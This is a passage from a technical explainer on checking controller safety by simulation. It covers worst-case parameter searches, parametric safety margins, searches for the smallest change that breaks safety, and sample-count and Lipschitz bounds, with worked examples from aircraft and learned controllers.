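| Genetic algorithm with gradient steps | 23 of 25 | 3,080 on average |
| Differential evolution with gradient steps | 25 of 25 | 1,867 on average |

The genetic algorithm's other 17 searches ended near the worst case, so counting only the searches that reached it understates the algorithm's usefulness. Adding gradient steps helped both methods, because they quickly reach the exact minimum once the population has found the region around it. At the worst case, the aircraft's inertia lay inside its range rather than at either limit, so a test of only extreme values would have missed that case. But such a test needs only 32 simulations at one flight condition, and Menon and colleagues do not report how close its result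 would have come. For five parameters, an engineer might reasonably simulate all 32 combinations of extreme values first, then start a search from the worst one.

### Grid tests, a search and random runs

Engineers can also combine these methods. Weiser did so in *Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System for High Altitude Long Endurance Aircraft* (2025) for HAP-alpha, an uncrewed solar-powered aircraft from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The aircraft has a wingspan of 27 metres and a planned mass of only 136 kg, and it flies so slowly that a gust can push it out of its safe speed range.

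The engineers first ran automatic tests covering commands, gusts and faults at three altitudes and four speeds. The tests took about two hours on an ordinary 16-core computer, so the engineers could repeat them after every major change to the software. About 4% of the tests failed. Some were false alarms, in which a protective function had intervened as planned, but gusts caused real failures by pushing the aircraft past its limits before the controller could respond.

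A worst-case search over eleven parameters followed. Six aerodynamic values could vary by 15% either way and the centre of gravity by 0.1 metres. The search also varied the altitude, airspeed, and the length and direction of a gust. It combined a genetic algorithm with pattern search and covered six criteria at once. Joos (2015) notes in *Application of Optimization-based Worst Case Analysis to Control Law Assessment in Aerospace* that handling several criteria in one search saves simulations, because each run provides a result for all of them.

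| Quantity | Worst value found | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Roll angle | 8.6° | 10° |
| Vertical load factor | 2.39 g | 2 g |
| Airspeed divided by maximum permitted airspeed | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| Stall speed divided by airspeed | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Bending moment at the tail | 103 N·m | 120 N·m |
| Bending moment at the wing root | 2,700 N·m | 2,800 N·m |

The aircraft broke three of the six limits. For each of the three, Weiser fixed the aerodynamic values and centre of gravity at their worst-case settings and ran 3,000 simulations with random altitudes, airspeeds and gusts. A fourth set of 3,000 used the nominal values. Weiser based the 3,000 runs per set on a statistical target for rare failures. None of the 12,000 runs produced a worse result than the search had found.

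This is good evidence that the search had found the worst combinations of gust and flight condition for those four aircraft. It is weaker evidence that the search had found the worst aerodynamic parameters, because the random runs never tried other values. A fifth set of values could produce an even worse outcome, and those runs would not have revealed it.

The random runs revealed more about causes. The load factor exceeded its limit about equally often in all four sets, so the aerodynamic values made no visible difference. Retuning the controller is therefore unlikely to help, and Weiser recommends permitting only weaker gusts. However, the aircraft flew too fast or came too close to a stall only with the aerodynamic values that the search had found for that failure, so random runs of the nominal aircraft alone would have missed both failures.

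The result of a search always depends on the ranges it covers. In *HAP-ALPHA*, Weiser and Kier (2026) reported another search on the same aircraft with somewhat stricter safety limits. The worst roll angle was again 8.6 degrees, but it now counted as a violation because the limit had dropped to 7 degrees. They then restricted the search to the conditions planned for the first flight tests, with altitudes up to 500 metres and an airspeed of 10 metres per second. This narrower search found no violations, although the load factor reached its limit of 2.0 g.

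Weiser and Kier also ran 1,000 simulations with random aerodynamic values, and the aircraft stayed just within its stall limit in all of them. The search had found a clear violation of that limit, but the two results are not directly comparable because the search could start from airspeeds as low as 8 metres per second, while the random runs started from at least 9.

### Why no search certifies the worst case

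Suppose a search of the whole box finishes after 5,000 runs and its lowest score is positive. A second aircraft could behave identically at all 5,000 settings but have a negative score at an untested setting between them. The search would make the same choices and report the same result for both aircraft, so the engineer could not tell from the scores which of the two is the real one.

Baritompa and Stephens (1996) prove general versions of this argument in *Global optimization requires global information*. A deterministic search that uses only local information is guaranteed to find the lowest value only if its samples eventually come arbitrarily close to every point, which no finite search can do. Random choices don't remove the limit, since they also show that there are functions on which simulated annealing, as used in practice, has a chance of success as small as one likes. Such functions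 may be rare among real aircraft, but the search cannot rule them out. Neumaier likewise explains in *My Views on Some Global Optimization Methods* that a method that only calls a black-box function can always have missed the optimum, and that a guarantee requires information about the whole problem.

One example of such information is a bound on how fast the score can change. If the score cannot fall by more than 2 for each unit of distance, a score of 0.1 at a tested setting shows that every setting within 0.05 of it is safe, and enough tests can show that the whole box is safe. Engineers usually have no such bound for a detailed aircraft simulation.

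The European project COFCLUO, which worked on clearance methods for Airbus, divided its techniques into two groups. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, an optimiser can prove that an aircraft is unsafe at a particular point, but it can clear a region only if it reaches the global optimum. Other techniques can clear a whole region at once but may reject a safe one. Airbus engineers relied mainly on grids and random runs at the time. The company intended to use the new methods in development and perhaps propose them to the authorities later.

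Varga's stability score can never fall below −1, its value at the centre of the ellipse, and this bound occasionally shows that a search has found almost the worst possible case. For HIRM+'s roll loop with the full parameter list, the optimiser found a frequency response that passed almost exactly through the centre, so no other setting could be noticeably worse. This happened at an angle of attack of 32 degrees, where Varga advises caution because the controller has a limiter at 29 degrees. The bound is also useful only when the lowest score found is close to −1. If the lowest score found is 0.1, the true minimum could be anywhere between −1 and 0.1.

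## Finding the smallest change that breaks safety

A worst-case search shows how badly a controller can do within limits that the engineer chose in advance. It does not show how far the real machine can depart from the model before anything goes wrong. For that, the engineer looks for the smallest violating deviation, the point of the unsafe region nearest to the nominal parameters:

minimise ‖δ − δ0‖ subject to Γ(δ) < 0,

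where ‖δ − δ0‖ is the distance between δ and δ0 after scaling.

The two searches usually end in different places. If the cart's gain can range from 0 to 2, the worst-case search ends at 0, where the cart never moves and scores −0.9. That only confirms that a dead motor is bad. The smallest violating deviation lies just below a gain of 0.461, where the score has barely turned negative. A loss of about 0.54 makes the cart miss its deadline, while it takes a rise of 0.875 to send it through the wall, so the answer is 0.54. (Strictly, there is no smallest one. At the boundary itself the score is zero, which counts as safe, and every unsafe gain has another slightly closer to nominal. In practice engineers report the boundary.)

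Adding the sensor factor s as a second parameter brings the nearest unsafe point closer to nominal, because two moderate errors together can make the system as unsafe as one large error. This point is at g = s ≈ 0.679, and its distance from nominal is √(0.321² + 0.321²), or about 0.454. If the scaling stays the same, adding a parameter cannot increase this distance, because all the old violations still exist. Two controllers' distances are therefore comparable only if the engineer varied the same parameters for both.

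### Growing a box until it touches

Aerospace engineers worked on this problem well before anyone studied it for learned controllers. In *Figures of Merit for Control Verification* (2008), Crespo, Kenny and Giesy place a ball or a box around the nominal point and enlarge it, keeping its proportions, until it touches the unsafe region. The point of contact is the smallest violating deviation, and the size of the ball or box at contact is the parametric safety margin.

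For a ball, the margin is the radius. For a box, the engineer first chooses a half-length mᵢ for each parameter, in proportion to how uncertain that parameter is. The box has to grow by the factor

α = max over i of |δᵢ − δ0ᵢ| / mᵢ

to reach a point δ, and the nearest unsafe point is the one with the smallest α. The margin is then α‖m‖, half the diagonal of the enlarged box.

With half-lengths of 1 for both of the cart's parameters, the box touches the unsafe region at its lower corner, where α is 0.321. The actuator gain and the sensor factor can therefore both be wrong by up to 32% in either direction at the same time without breaking the specification. If the engineer knows the sensor factor five times more precisely and sets its half-length to 0.2, the box grows until α is 0.489, which allows an error of 49% in the gain but only 10% in the sensor. Both results are correct, and the more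 useful one is the one whose half-lengths better describe the real uncertainty.

With a ball of permitted errors, a large error in one parameter reduces the error allowed in the others. A box allows each parameter its full range regardless of the others, which is closer to how engineers normally write tolerances.

The margin is negative if the controller already violates the specification at the nominal parameters. Its size is then the distance to the nearest parameter values at which the controller meets the specification. Crespo and colleagues include this case so that an automatic design program can distinguish a controller that fails narrowly from one that fails badly.

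They also compute a separate margin for each requirement. If the controller passes at the nominal point, the overall margin is the smallest of these. The cart's margins for gain alone are 0.54 for the deadline and 0.875 for the wall, so an engineer who wants more tolerance should work on the deadline first.

### Eleven controllers for two masses and a spring

In a design problem from the 1990 American Control Conference, a spring connects two masses. The controller pushes the first mass but measures only the position of the second. Crespo and colleagues computed the margins of eleven controllers that other researchers had designed for this problem using several methods.

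The researchers varied six parameters together: the two masses, the spring stiffness, a nonlinear part of the spring force, the actuator lag and the loop gain. The half-lengths of their ranges were 4, 4, 5, 2, 1 and 2, so they assumed four times as much uncertainty in each mass as in the lag, though they acknowledge that these values are subjective. Each controller had to keep the loop stable, bring the second mass to within 0.1 of its resting position 15 seconds after a sudden push, and keep its own command between −1 and 1.

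Only three of the eleven (W1, B1 and B2) met all three requirements at the nominal parameters. The table shows these three and two others.

| Controller | Gain margin | Stability | Settling | Command limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 15.1 dB | 0.562 | 0.212 | never met |
| W2 | 6.0 dB | 0.754 | −0.024 | 0.639 |
| W1 | 3.3 dB | 0.501 | 0.001 | 0.517 |
| B1 | 1.8 dB | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| B2 | 2.8 dB | 0.437 | 0.038 | 0.141 |

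W2's stability margin in the six-parameter space is about a third larger than D's, even though D has a much larger gain margin. D's gain margin is 15.1 dB, a factor of about 5.7, compared with a factor of 2 for W2. But D's box allows the gain to change by only 14% while the masses change by 28% and the stiffness by 35%. Crespo and colleagues explain that gain and phase margins are unreliable here because they don't account for how the plant depends on its physical parameters.

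B2 has the largest overall margin, 0.038, although seven of the other ten controllers have a larger gain margin. Even so, B2 is guaranteed to meet the specification only while the masses stay within about 1.9% of nominal, the stiffness within 2.3% and the gain within 0.9%. Crespo and colleagues estimated that B2 would break at least one requirement 87% of the time under the probability distributions they assumed for the six parameters.

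Crespo and colleagues repeated the comparison with a ball, after converting each parameter to a scale on which its assumed distribution becomes a standard normal one. Distances on this scale are roughly in standard deviations. B2 again had the best overall margin, but D now had a larger stability margin than W2, 2.366 against 2.147. They call their assessments consistent, which is fair for B2's overall lead but not for D and W2, because their order depends on the scale.

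### The two-layer search

In this test, one calculation at each parameter setting was enough to check the requirements. A learned controller that can start in many states needs a separate search at every setting, just to find the worst run. Zhang and colleagues therefore put one search inside another. Their algorithm takes the adjustable simulator, the controller, the specification, the permitted range of parameters and a function f that rates each setting. It has thirteen lines:

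1. Record that there is no best violation yet.
2. Choose a first group of settings from the permitted range.
3. Repeat the lines below until the budget runs out.
4. Start an empty list of ratings.
5. Take the next setting δ from the group.
6. Set the simulator's parameters to δ.
7. Search for the lowest-scoring run at δ and call its score γ.
8. Compute the rating v = f(δ, γ).
9. Add v to the list.
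10. Go back to line 5 until the group is finished.
11. Update the best violation found so far.
12. Use the ratings to choose the next group of settings.
13. Go back to line 3.

Line 7 is the lower layer and can use any falsifier. The other lines form the upper layer, where Zhang and colleagues mainly use CMA-ES. A falsifier ordinarily stops at its first violation, but Zhang and colleagues let it continue searching for lower scores because the depth of a violation guides the upper layer's search.

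On the cart, a first group of gains might be 0.3, 0.7, 1.4 and 1.95, with scores of about −0.154, 0.083, 0.100 and −0.060. The gains 0.3 and 1.95 are violations, and 0.3 is nearer to nominal, so line 11 records it with a distance of 0.7. The next group might include 0.4 and 0.5, which score −0.045 and 0.022. Because 0.4 is also a violation, the distance drops to 0.6, and the boundary must lie between 0.4 and 0.5. A few more rounds would bring the distance close to 0.54.

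The obvious shortcut is to treat the parameters, starting states and inputs as one long list of unknowns, and to have an existing falsifier minimise the distance plus the score. Zhang and colleagues used this one-layer search as their baseline. The cart shows what is wrong with it:

| Gain | Distance | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (nominal) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.46 (just unsafe) | 0.54 | −0.001 | 0.539 |
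| 0 (dead motor) | 1.00 | −0.900 | 0.100 |

The sum is lowest at the nominal gain, where nothing is wrong, and almost as low for a dead motor. The point the engineer wants, a mild violation close to the boundary, has a much higher sum than either, because its slightly negative score barely lowers the sum while its distance from the nominal gain raises it. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect in their heat maps, where the one-layer search avoided small deviations that barely violated the specification.

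### Comparing runs when the scores are alike

The upper layer can also lose its way when neighbouring settings have nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues add a second signal, based on the idea that a learned controller overfits to the plant it trained on. They take the worst run at the nominal parameters and the worst run at δ, write each as a list of numbers, and compute the cosine similarity:

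similarity(δ) = (Tr_δ · Tr_δ0) / (‖Tr_δ‖ ‖Tr_δ0‖).

The similarity is 1 when the two lists are proportional to each other and falls as the runs take different shapes. Line 8 adds it to the score. Since the upper layer searches for low scores, this term steers the search towards settings where the plant behaves differently from the nominal one.

As the gain rises from 1.0 to 1.5, the cart's score hardly changes, but the similarity of its first six positions to those in the nominal run falls from 1 to 0.92. At a gain of 1.8, the similarity is 0.81.

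Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the two CarRun deviations whose order depended on the scaling. On their scale the two are almost equally far from nominal, and their worst-case scores are also close:

| Turn and speed multipliers | Distance | Score | Similarity | Score plus similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.566, 0.409 | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.900 | 1.030 |
| 15.136, 0.447 | 0.184 | 0.125 | 0.995 | 1.120 |

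The score alone slightly favours the second deviation. Adding the similarity gives the first a clearly lower rating, so the search continues in the first deviation's direction, which is considered more likely to lead to a violation.

How much each of the two signals counts depends on the units of the specification. CarRun's scores are near 0.1, so a 0.095 difference in similarity easily outweighs a 0.005 difference in score. For a gearbox whose score is a margin of several hundred rpm, the similarity would hardly matter. Cosine similarity also ignores overall size. A run whose values are all 20% larger than the nominal run's has a similarity of 1, although it may come much closer to a limit.

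### Results for six learned controllers

Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on six systems with learned controllers. Each run could use up to 10,000 simulations. The one-layer search could divide them among settings in any way, while the two-layer searches tried 100 settings with 100 simulations each. A 20 by 20 heat map with 100 simulations per cell would take 40,000. They ran each method three times, and the table gives the smallest scaled distance from the three runs.

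| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar Lander | no violation found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car-Circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | could not run | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The two-layer search found a smaller safety-breaking change than the one-layer search in every test where both produced a result, though the difference was only 1% on the water tank. The one-layer search could not run on the cruise-control test because the existing tool could not represent the parameters.

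Adding the similarity improved the results on four systems and worsened them on two. On cruise control, the number of violations rose from 43 to 110, but the nearest one was 25% farther away. On the water tank, the search found fewer violations (45 instead of 54), and the nearest was also farther away. The average distance of the violations rose on four of the six systems, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to wider exploration. The average matters little here because the aim is to find the nearest violation.

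Three runs are too few to settle the closer comparisons. The group's 2023 preprint gives the results of individual runs, including the same 43 violations for the plain two-layer search on cruise control. The nearest violations in those three runs were at 0.13, 0.11 and 0.17. The gap between 0.110 and 0.138 is smaller than this spread, so the similarity may not have done harm on cruise control. Its small advantage on CarRun may likewise be due to chance.

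In the preprint's comparison of CMA-ES with random sampling, ten controllers had violations. CMA-ES found the closer violation for seven of them, and random sampling did for the other three. On the learned Cart-Pole controller, random sampling found a violation at a distance of 0.26, about as close as the later search with the similarity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that CMA-ES is more efficient, mainly because its violations are much closer on average. Its advantage in the smallest distance is less consistent.

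Taking the nearest violation found by either method gives a comparison of classical and learned controllers that differs from the one based on the size of the unsafe region:

| System | Classical controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Water tank | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Both Lunar Lander controllers can fail after a very small deviation from the nominal point, although the classical one appeared to have the smaller unsafe region. On the water tank, the learned controller tolerates a deviation about five times as large as the classical one does.

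A scaled distance is easier to judge in physical terms. For CarRun, a distance of 0.156 corresponds to a 23% change in steering gain alone or a 19% change in speed gain alone. Errors of that size are ordinary. For example, the small drone described earlier loses about 18% of its thrust as its battery runs down.

### A search that stops too early

These searches can overestimate the distance to the smallest change that breaks safety but never underestimate it, so a search that misses that change makes the controller look more tolerant than it is.

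The upper layer can settle on the wrong part of the boundary. For the cart, a local search starting from high gains would find the boundary at 1.875 and report a margin of 0.875, which is 62% too large. *Robust Control Design for Uncertain Nonlinear Dynamic Systems* (Kenny, Crespo and colleagues) calls such a margin "spuriously larger". The paper applies the method to a laboratory pendulum on a cart, with a movable weight and an uncertain motor constant as the two parameters, and uses a gradient-based optimiser that can get stuck in this way.

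They recommend testing a few points inside the supposedly safe box and restarting the search from any that fail. For the cart, the false margin would cover gains from 0.125 to 1.875, and about 19% of that interval is unsafe. Ten random tests would have an 88% chance of hitting the unsafe part, but they would probably miss a much smaller unsafe part.

The lower layer can also miss the failing run at an unsafe setting. The upper layer then treats that setting as safe and searches farther out. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) describes CMA-ES as a mostly local method and gives an example in which it almost always stops immediately because all the neighbouring inputs have the same score. In another example, adding a clause to the specification changed the scores, and the number of successful searches fell to zero even though the failing run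 still existed.

The quality of the search can greatly affect the reported distance. For Car-Circle, the distance fell from 0.143 to 0.102 and then to 0.068 as the method changed, although the controller stayed the same. For CarRun, the 2023 preprint lists a violation at 0.14, closer than the later paper's best of 0.156. If both used the same controller and scaling, the later figure is at least 10% too large. An engineer should report such a distance with the search budget and, preferably, results from several separate runs.

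### Whether small deviations are likelier

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for looking for the nearest violation. Small deviations are more likely in practice, and improving a controller is expensive, so designers should deal with the likely problems first. Both reasons depend on a deviation's distance being a good guide to its likelihood.

Distance from the nominal values is a good guide to how likely a change is when the real parameters scatter evenly around those values and the scale matches their spread. But many physical changes are one-sided, such as an ageing battery lowering the actuator gain. If the gain can only fall, a violation at 1.2 is irrelevant, even if the nearest violation below nominal is farther away, at 0.5. Parameters can also change together, as when one weak battery affects all four motors of a drone. With a ball or box around the nominal values, that combined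 change counts as no more likely than one in which two motors weaken and two get stronger.

Even with a single parameter, which violation is nearest can depend on the scale. Subtracting gains makes the cart's smallest violating deviation a loss of 0.54. Control engineers usually compare gains as ratios, in decibels. On that scale, the lower limit of 0.461 is 6.7 dB below nominal and the upper limit of 1.875 is only 5.5 dB above it, so the smallest violating deviation is instead the rise that sends the cart through the wall. Subtraction probably suits a gain that drifts by small fixed amounts, and ratios suit a gain that is the product of several independent factors.

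When many parameters vary, most machines can be some distance from nominal even if a setting near nominal is the most likely single value. If six independent parameters each follow a normal distribution, only about 1.4% of machines have a combined error within one standard deviation of the nominal point, and half are more than 2.3 standard deviations away. A controller with a slightly larger margin can therefore fail on more machines if its unsafe region is much bigger farther out. This happened in the test of the eleven controllers, where B1 had a larger overall margin than W1 (0.003 against 0.001) but also a higher estimated probability of failure (98% against 91%). Crespo and colleagues point out that the margin measures how close failure is to the nominal point, while the probability measures how much of the whole range fails.

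The score at the nominal parameters does not determine the distance to the boundary. *Quantifying the Safety of Trajectories using Peak-Minimizing Control* (2023) describes two runs of the same system, from different starting points, that pass nearly equally close to the unsafe set. One needs a stronger disturbance to push it in, so it is safer by that measure. Similarly, the cart has the same score at gains of 1.0 and 1.5, but a cart with a gain of 1.5 is only 0.375 from the boundary, compared with 0.54 for the nominal cart.

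Zhang and colleagues use ordinary straight-line distance and leave other measures to future work. One candidate is the Wasserstein distance, which compares two probability distributions by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Applied to the plant's next state, it would compare changes in mass and friction by their effects on the motion, so the engineer would no longer need to put kilograms and friction coefficients on a common scale. But it would still measure how much a change affects the plant, not how likely the change is.

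### Neighbouring problems in 2026

More recent methods address parts of this problem but do not minimise the distance to nominal. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a language model to search for any starting state and input that violate a specification. In its running example, a car's automatic transmission, the starting state is fixed and the model varies only the throttle and brake. Such a falsifier could carry out line 7 of the two-layer algorithm, but the upper layer would still have to choose the plant parameters.

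*ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its samples near the boundary between success and failure for robots that pick up and place objects. It varies eight conditions, including friction, the object's mass, noise in the joint positions and the number of obstacles. Friction and mass are on logarithmic scales, so equal ratios count as equal steps. Another condition is the object's shape, which can be a box, a cylinder, a sphere or irregular. These shapes have no natural distances between them, so an engineer would have to assign distances by hand or search for the smallest violating deviation separately for each shape.

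*CORE-RL* (2026) tests learned controllers on a fixed grid, with mass and friction at 0.75, 1 and 1.25 times their nominal values and 10,000 runs at each setting. One controller, for a simulated car, is allowed to fail in at most 5% of runs, but it failed in 19.9% at the nominal setting. With nominal or reduced mass, the rate stayed between 18.3% and 21.6% at every level of friction. Searching for this controller's smallest violating deviation is pointless because it already exceeds the limit with no deviation. In Crespo and colleagues' terms, its margin is negative. None of those six settings meets the limit, so they don't show how far away an acceptable setting might be.

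## What a sweep without violations proves

A violating run proves that the simulated system is unsafe at that setting, but a sweep without violations, however many runs it includes, proves nothing by itself about the settings between the tested ones. An engineer can draw conclusions about the untested settings only by adding an assumption, and any of several would suffice.

### Clean runs at random settings

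Suppose the engineer draws every setting independently from a fixed probability distribution, and each draw has the same probability p of failing. N draws are then all clean with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is greater than some limit ε, this is less than (1 − ε)^N. The engineer makes N large enough to bring that down to a small number β:

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, so N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the division gives 2,994.2, so the engineer needs 2,995 clean runs. This is why Weiser used 3,000 runs per set for the solar aircraft, aiming to show a failure probability below one in a thousand.

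| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,375 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 138,149 |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra runs, but ruling out a failure probability ten times smaller takes ten times as many. The same 2,995 runs are enough whether the sweep varies two parameters or two hundred.

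The 95% means that if the true failure probability were above 0.1%, the test would have at least a 95% chance of finding a violation. It does not mean that the controller has a 95% chance of being safe. For example, if the cart's gain is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.9, the unsafe gains, those above 1.875, make up about 1.8% of the range. Among engineers who each test 300 random gains, only about one in 220 would see no violation and wrongly conclude that less than 1% of the range is unsafe.

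The formula also applies to the fuel controllers that never failed in Zhang and colleagues' random sweeps. With no violation in 300 random settings, the unsafe share of the tested range is below 1% at 95% confidence, provided the search at each setting would have found any violation there.

Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, give a rule based on the worst score found, which is more informative than the number of passes. After 2,995 random runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of such runs would score below the lowest score seen. If that score is well above zero, nearly all runs have some safety margin.

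They also give a rule for tests that allow some failures. If the engineer decides in advance to accept up to m failures, it is enough to take

N ≥ (m + ln(1/β) + √(2m·ln(1/β))) / ε.

Allowing one failure raises the requirement from about 3,000 runs to 6,444.

Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026) applied this kind of test to starting states in *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*. They first computed the states from which a simulated wheeled robot or drone should reach its path without breaking any constraint. For each of three cases, they then drew a million random states, simulated those inside the computed region, and found exactly one failure. So, with 99.9999% confidence, the failing states take up at most 17 millionths of the whole sampled range, apart from any errors in the numerical simulation. With no failures, the bound would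 have been about 14 millionths.

They simulated full runs rather than only a short stretch of motion from each state. The shorter test takes less computation, but a low failure rate on it does not limit the share of starting states that eventually fail, because many runs can pass through the same tiny patch of bad states.

### Estimating a failure rate

When failures do occur, an engineer may want to know how frequent they are. Let p̂ be the observed share of failing runs and p the true probability. The derivation starts from Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity with average a exceeds a level c with probability at most a/c. Applying it to an exponential of the total error gives, for any s > 0,

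P(p̂ − p ≥ t) ≤ e^(−sNt) · E[e^(s·Σ(Xᵢ − p))],

where E means the average, and Xᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. Because the runs are independent, the average on the right splits into N factors. Each factor is at most e^(s²/8), by a standard lemma for quantities between 0 and 1. The bound becomes e^(N(s²/8 − st)), which is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals e^(−2Nt²). The same bound applies to errors in the other direction, so the chance of being off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2Nt²). This is Hoeffding's bound, and setting it to β gives

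N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2t²).

The engineer needs 18,445 runs to estimate p within 0.01 at 95% confidence, and about 1.84 million to estimate it within 0.001, because the number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the error.

Hoeffding's bound is loose when failures are rare. After 18,445 clean runs, its one-sided version shows only that the failure probability p is below 0.9%, while the formula for clean runs gives 0.016%. In its software for a satellite benchmark, *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016) uses the clean-run formula to choose the number of samples for a worst-case estimate and a bound of Hoeffding's type to estimate a probability.

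### When the samples are not independent

Both formulas require independent samples, so neither applies to an optimiser such as CMA-ES, which bases new settings on earlier results. Its 10,000 simulations without violations may all lie in one part of the range. Using N = 10,000 anyway would give an unjustified upper bound of 0.03% on the failure probability.

Retuning causes a similar problem. Suppose an engineer tests a controller on 3,000 random settings, sees a failure, adjusts the controller and tests again until a version passes. If every version fails on 0.1% of settings, each has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. After 20 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is about 64%, even if each is tested on new random settings. Reusing the old settings is worse, because the engineer has adjusted the controller to pass those.

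Alamo and colleagues require fresh samples for every new version and make each test longer than the last. With no failures allowed, one of their rules for version k is

N = ln(π²k² / (6β)) / ε.

For the same 0.1% and 95%, the first version has to pass 3,494 runs and the tenth 8,099. The 95% then covers the whole sequence, however many versions the engineer tries. If the engineer fixes a list of 100 candidate controllers before drawing any samples, one set of 7,601 runs can be enough for all of them.

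An optimiser and a random test therefore work well together if the engineer searches for failures with the optimiser first, fixes the controller, and only then starts fresh random draws.

### Proving safety between grid points

Random sampling cannot rule out a small unsafe region, but a grid can if the engineer has a bound L, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the score changes with the parameters. A score of r at a tested setting then proves that every setting within r/L is safe.

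On the cart, gains above 1.25 make the first step overshoot to 1 − 0.8g. The wall margin is then 1.5 − 0.8g, which changes by 0.8 per unit of gain. With grid points 0.1 apart, every gain is within 0.05 of a tested one, so the margin differs by at most 0.04 between them. The grid is therefore fine enough wherever the tested wall margin exceeds 0.04, as it does at a gain of 1.8, where the margin is 0.06.

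The proof can also cover the deadline. For gains between 0.5 and 1.8, the settling margin changes more slowly than 0.8 per unit, so 0.8 is a valid limit on how fast the whole score changes. Fourteen runs, at 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 1.8, then prove that every gain in that range meets the full specification. Coverage is tightest between the first two runs. The score of 0.022 at 0.5 covers gains up to 0.528, and the score of 0.062 at 0.6 covers gains down to 0.523, so the intervals just overlap.

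The cost grows quickly with more parameters. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) gives the number of grid points needed for a box that extends a distance B either side of its centre in each of n parameters. If the smallest margin is r, then

points per axis ≥ 1 + B·L·√n / r.

The √n comes from the diagonal of a grid cell, since the worst-placed setting is in the middle of a cell. With B = 1 and the cart's values of L = 0.8 and r = 0.04, the formula gives these totals:

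| Parameters | Points per axis | Total settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 30 | 900 |
| 3 | 36 | 46,656 |
| 6 | 50 | 15.6 billion |

At one second per run, the last row would take almost 500 years. If the margin drops to zero anywhere in the box, this argument gives no finite number of points. An engineer therefore has to keep some distance from the boundary of the safe region.

Finding L is usually the harder problem. The cart's 0.8 comes from its equations, but a detailed simulator does not provide equations in usable form. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) proves stability from samples of a black-box system, but it too requires a valid Lipschitz bound on the system's motion. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), every feed-forward neural network built from standard layers other than attention layers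 has a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value after ordinary training. Even a known value for the network may not help much, because the loop applies the controller repeatedly. If a small difference can grow by 5% at each step, the bound allows it to grow about 130-fold after 100 steps.

The proof needs an upper bound on L, but estimating L from the runs gives only a lower bound. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) suggests sampling many pairs of points to estimate how fast the closed loop's motion can change, and it calls the result a lower bound. On the cart, the gains 1.0 and 1.5 have identical scores, so that pair gives an estimated L of zero, and a single run without violations would then seem to prove every gain safe.

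Some systems have no Lipschitz constant. When an object hits a wall or software switches modes, a tiny change in a parameter can greatly change the outcome. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) derives a certificate of this kind for learned simulators and notes that, for this reason, the certificate does not cover a wall in the simulated world. A learned controller can cause the same problem without an actual discontinuity. The learned cruise controller's score dropped so abruptly at one point that any valid L would be very large and would require a very fine grid.

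### A probability bound from a safety margin

The parametric safety margin offers another route from a finite calculation to a statement about probability. If the largest safe box around the nominal parameters really contains no violation, every failure lies outside it. Crespo and colleagues therefore bound the failure probability by the probability that the parameters fall outside the box. For independent parameters this is

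P(failure) ≤ 1 − P₁ · P₂ · … · Pₙ,

where Pᵢ is the probability that parameter i lies between its two sides of the box.

The cart tolerates errors of up to 32% in its actuator gain and sensor factor at the same time. If each follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, each stays within its limits with probability 99.87%, so the failure probability is at most about 0.27%. The actual failure probability is roughly four in a million, because most settings outside these limits are also safe. The bound becomes looser as parameters are added. With limits two standard deviations either side of the mean, it is 4.6% for one parameter and 24% for six.

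The box's main advantage is that it does not depend on the distribution. An engineer who changes their mind about the likely parameter values only has to recalculate the product, without running another simulation. But the result can change a lot, as when raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.15 increases the cart's bound from 0.27% to 6.4%. Crespo and colleagues write that such guarantees should be read "with the same level of rigor used to prescribe such a model".

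The box can also reduce the number of simulations that random sampling needs. In Crespo and colleagues' hybrid method, the engineer draws random settings as usual but simulates only those outside the box, since the result inside is already known. For the cart with a standard deviation of 0.1, simulating 1,000 settings outside the box is about as accurate as 377,000 ordinary random runs. The reduction was only moderate for the controllers they tested, which failed so often that few samples fell inside a safe box.

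All of this depends on finding the nearest violation. If a search misses the cart's lower gain limit, the supposed safe interval runs from 0.125 to 1.875. If the gain has a standard deviation of 0.2, the calculated bound on the failure probability is about 12 in a million, while the true probability is about 0.35%, nearly 300 times as high.

### Conformal verification

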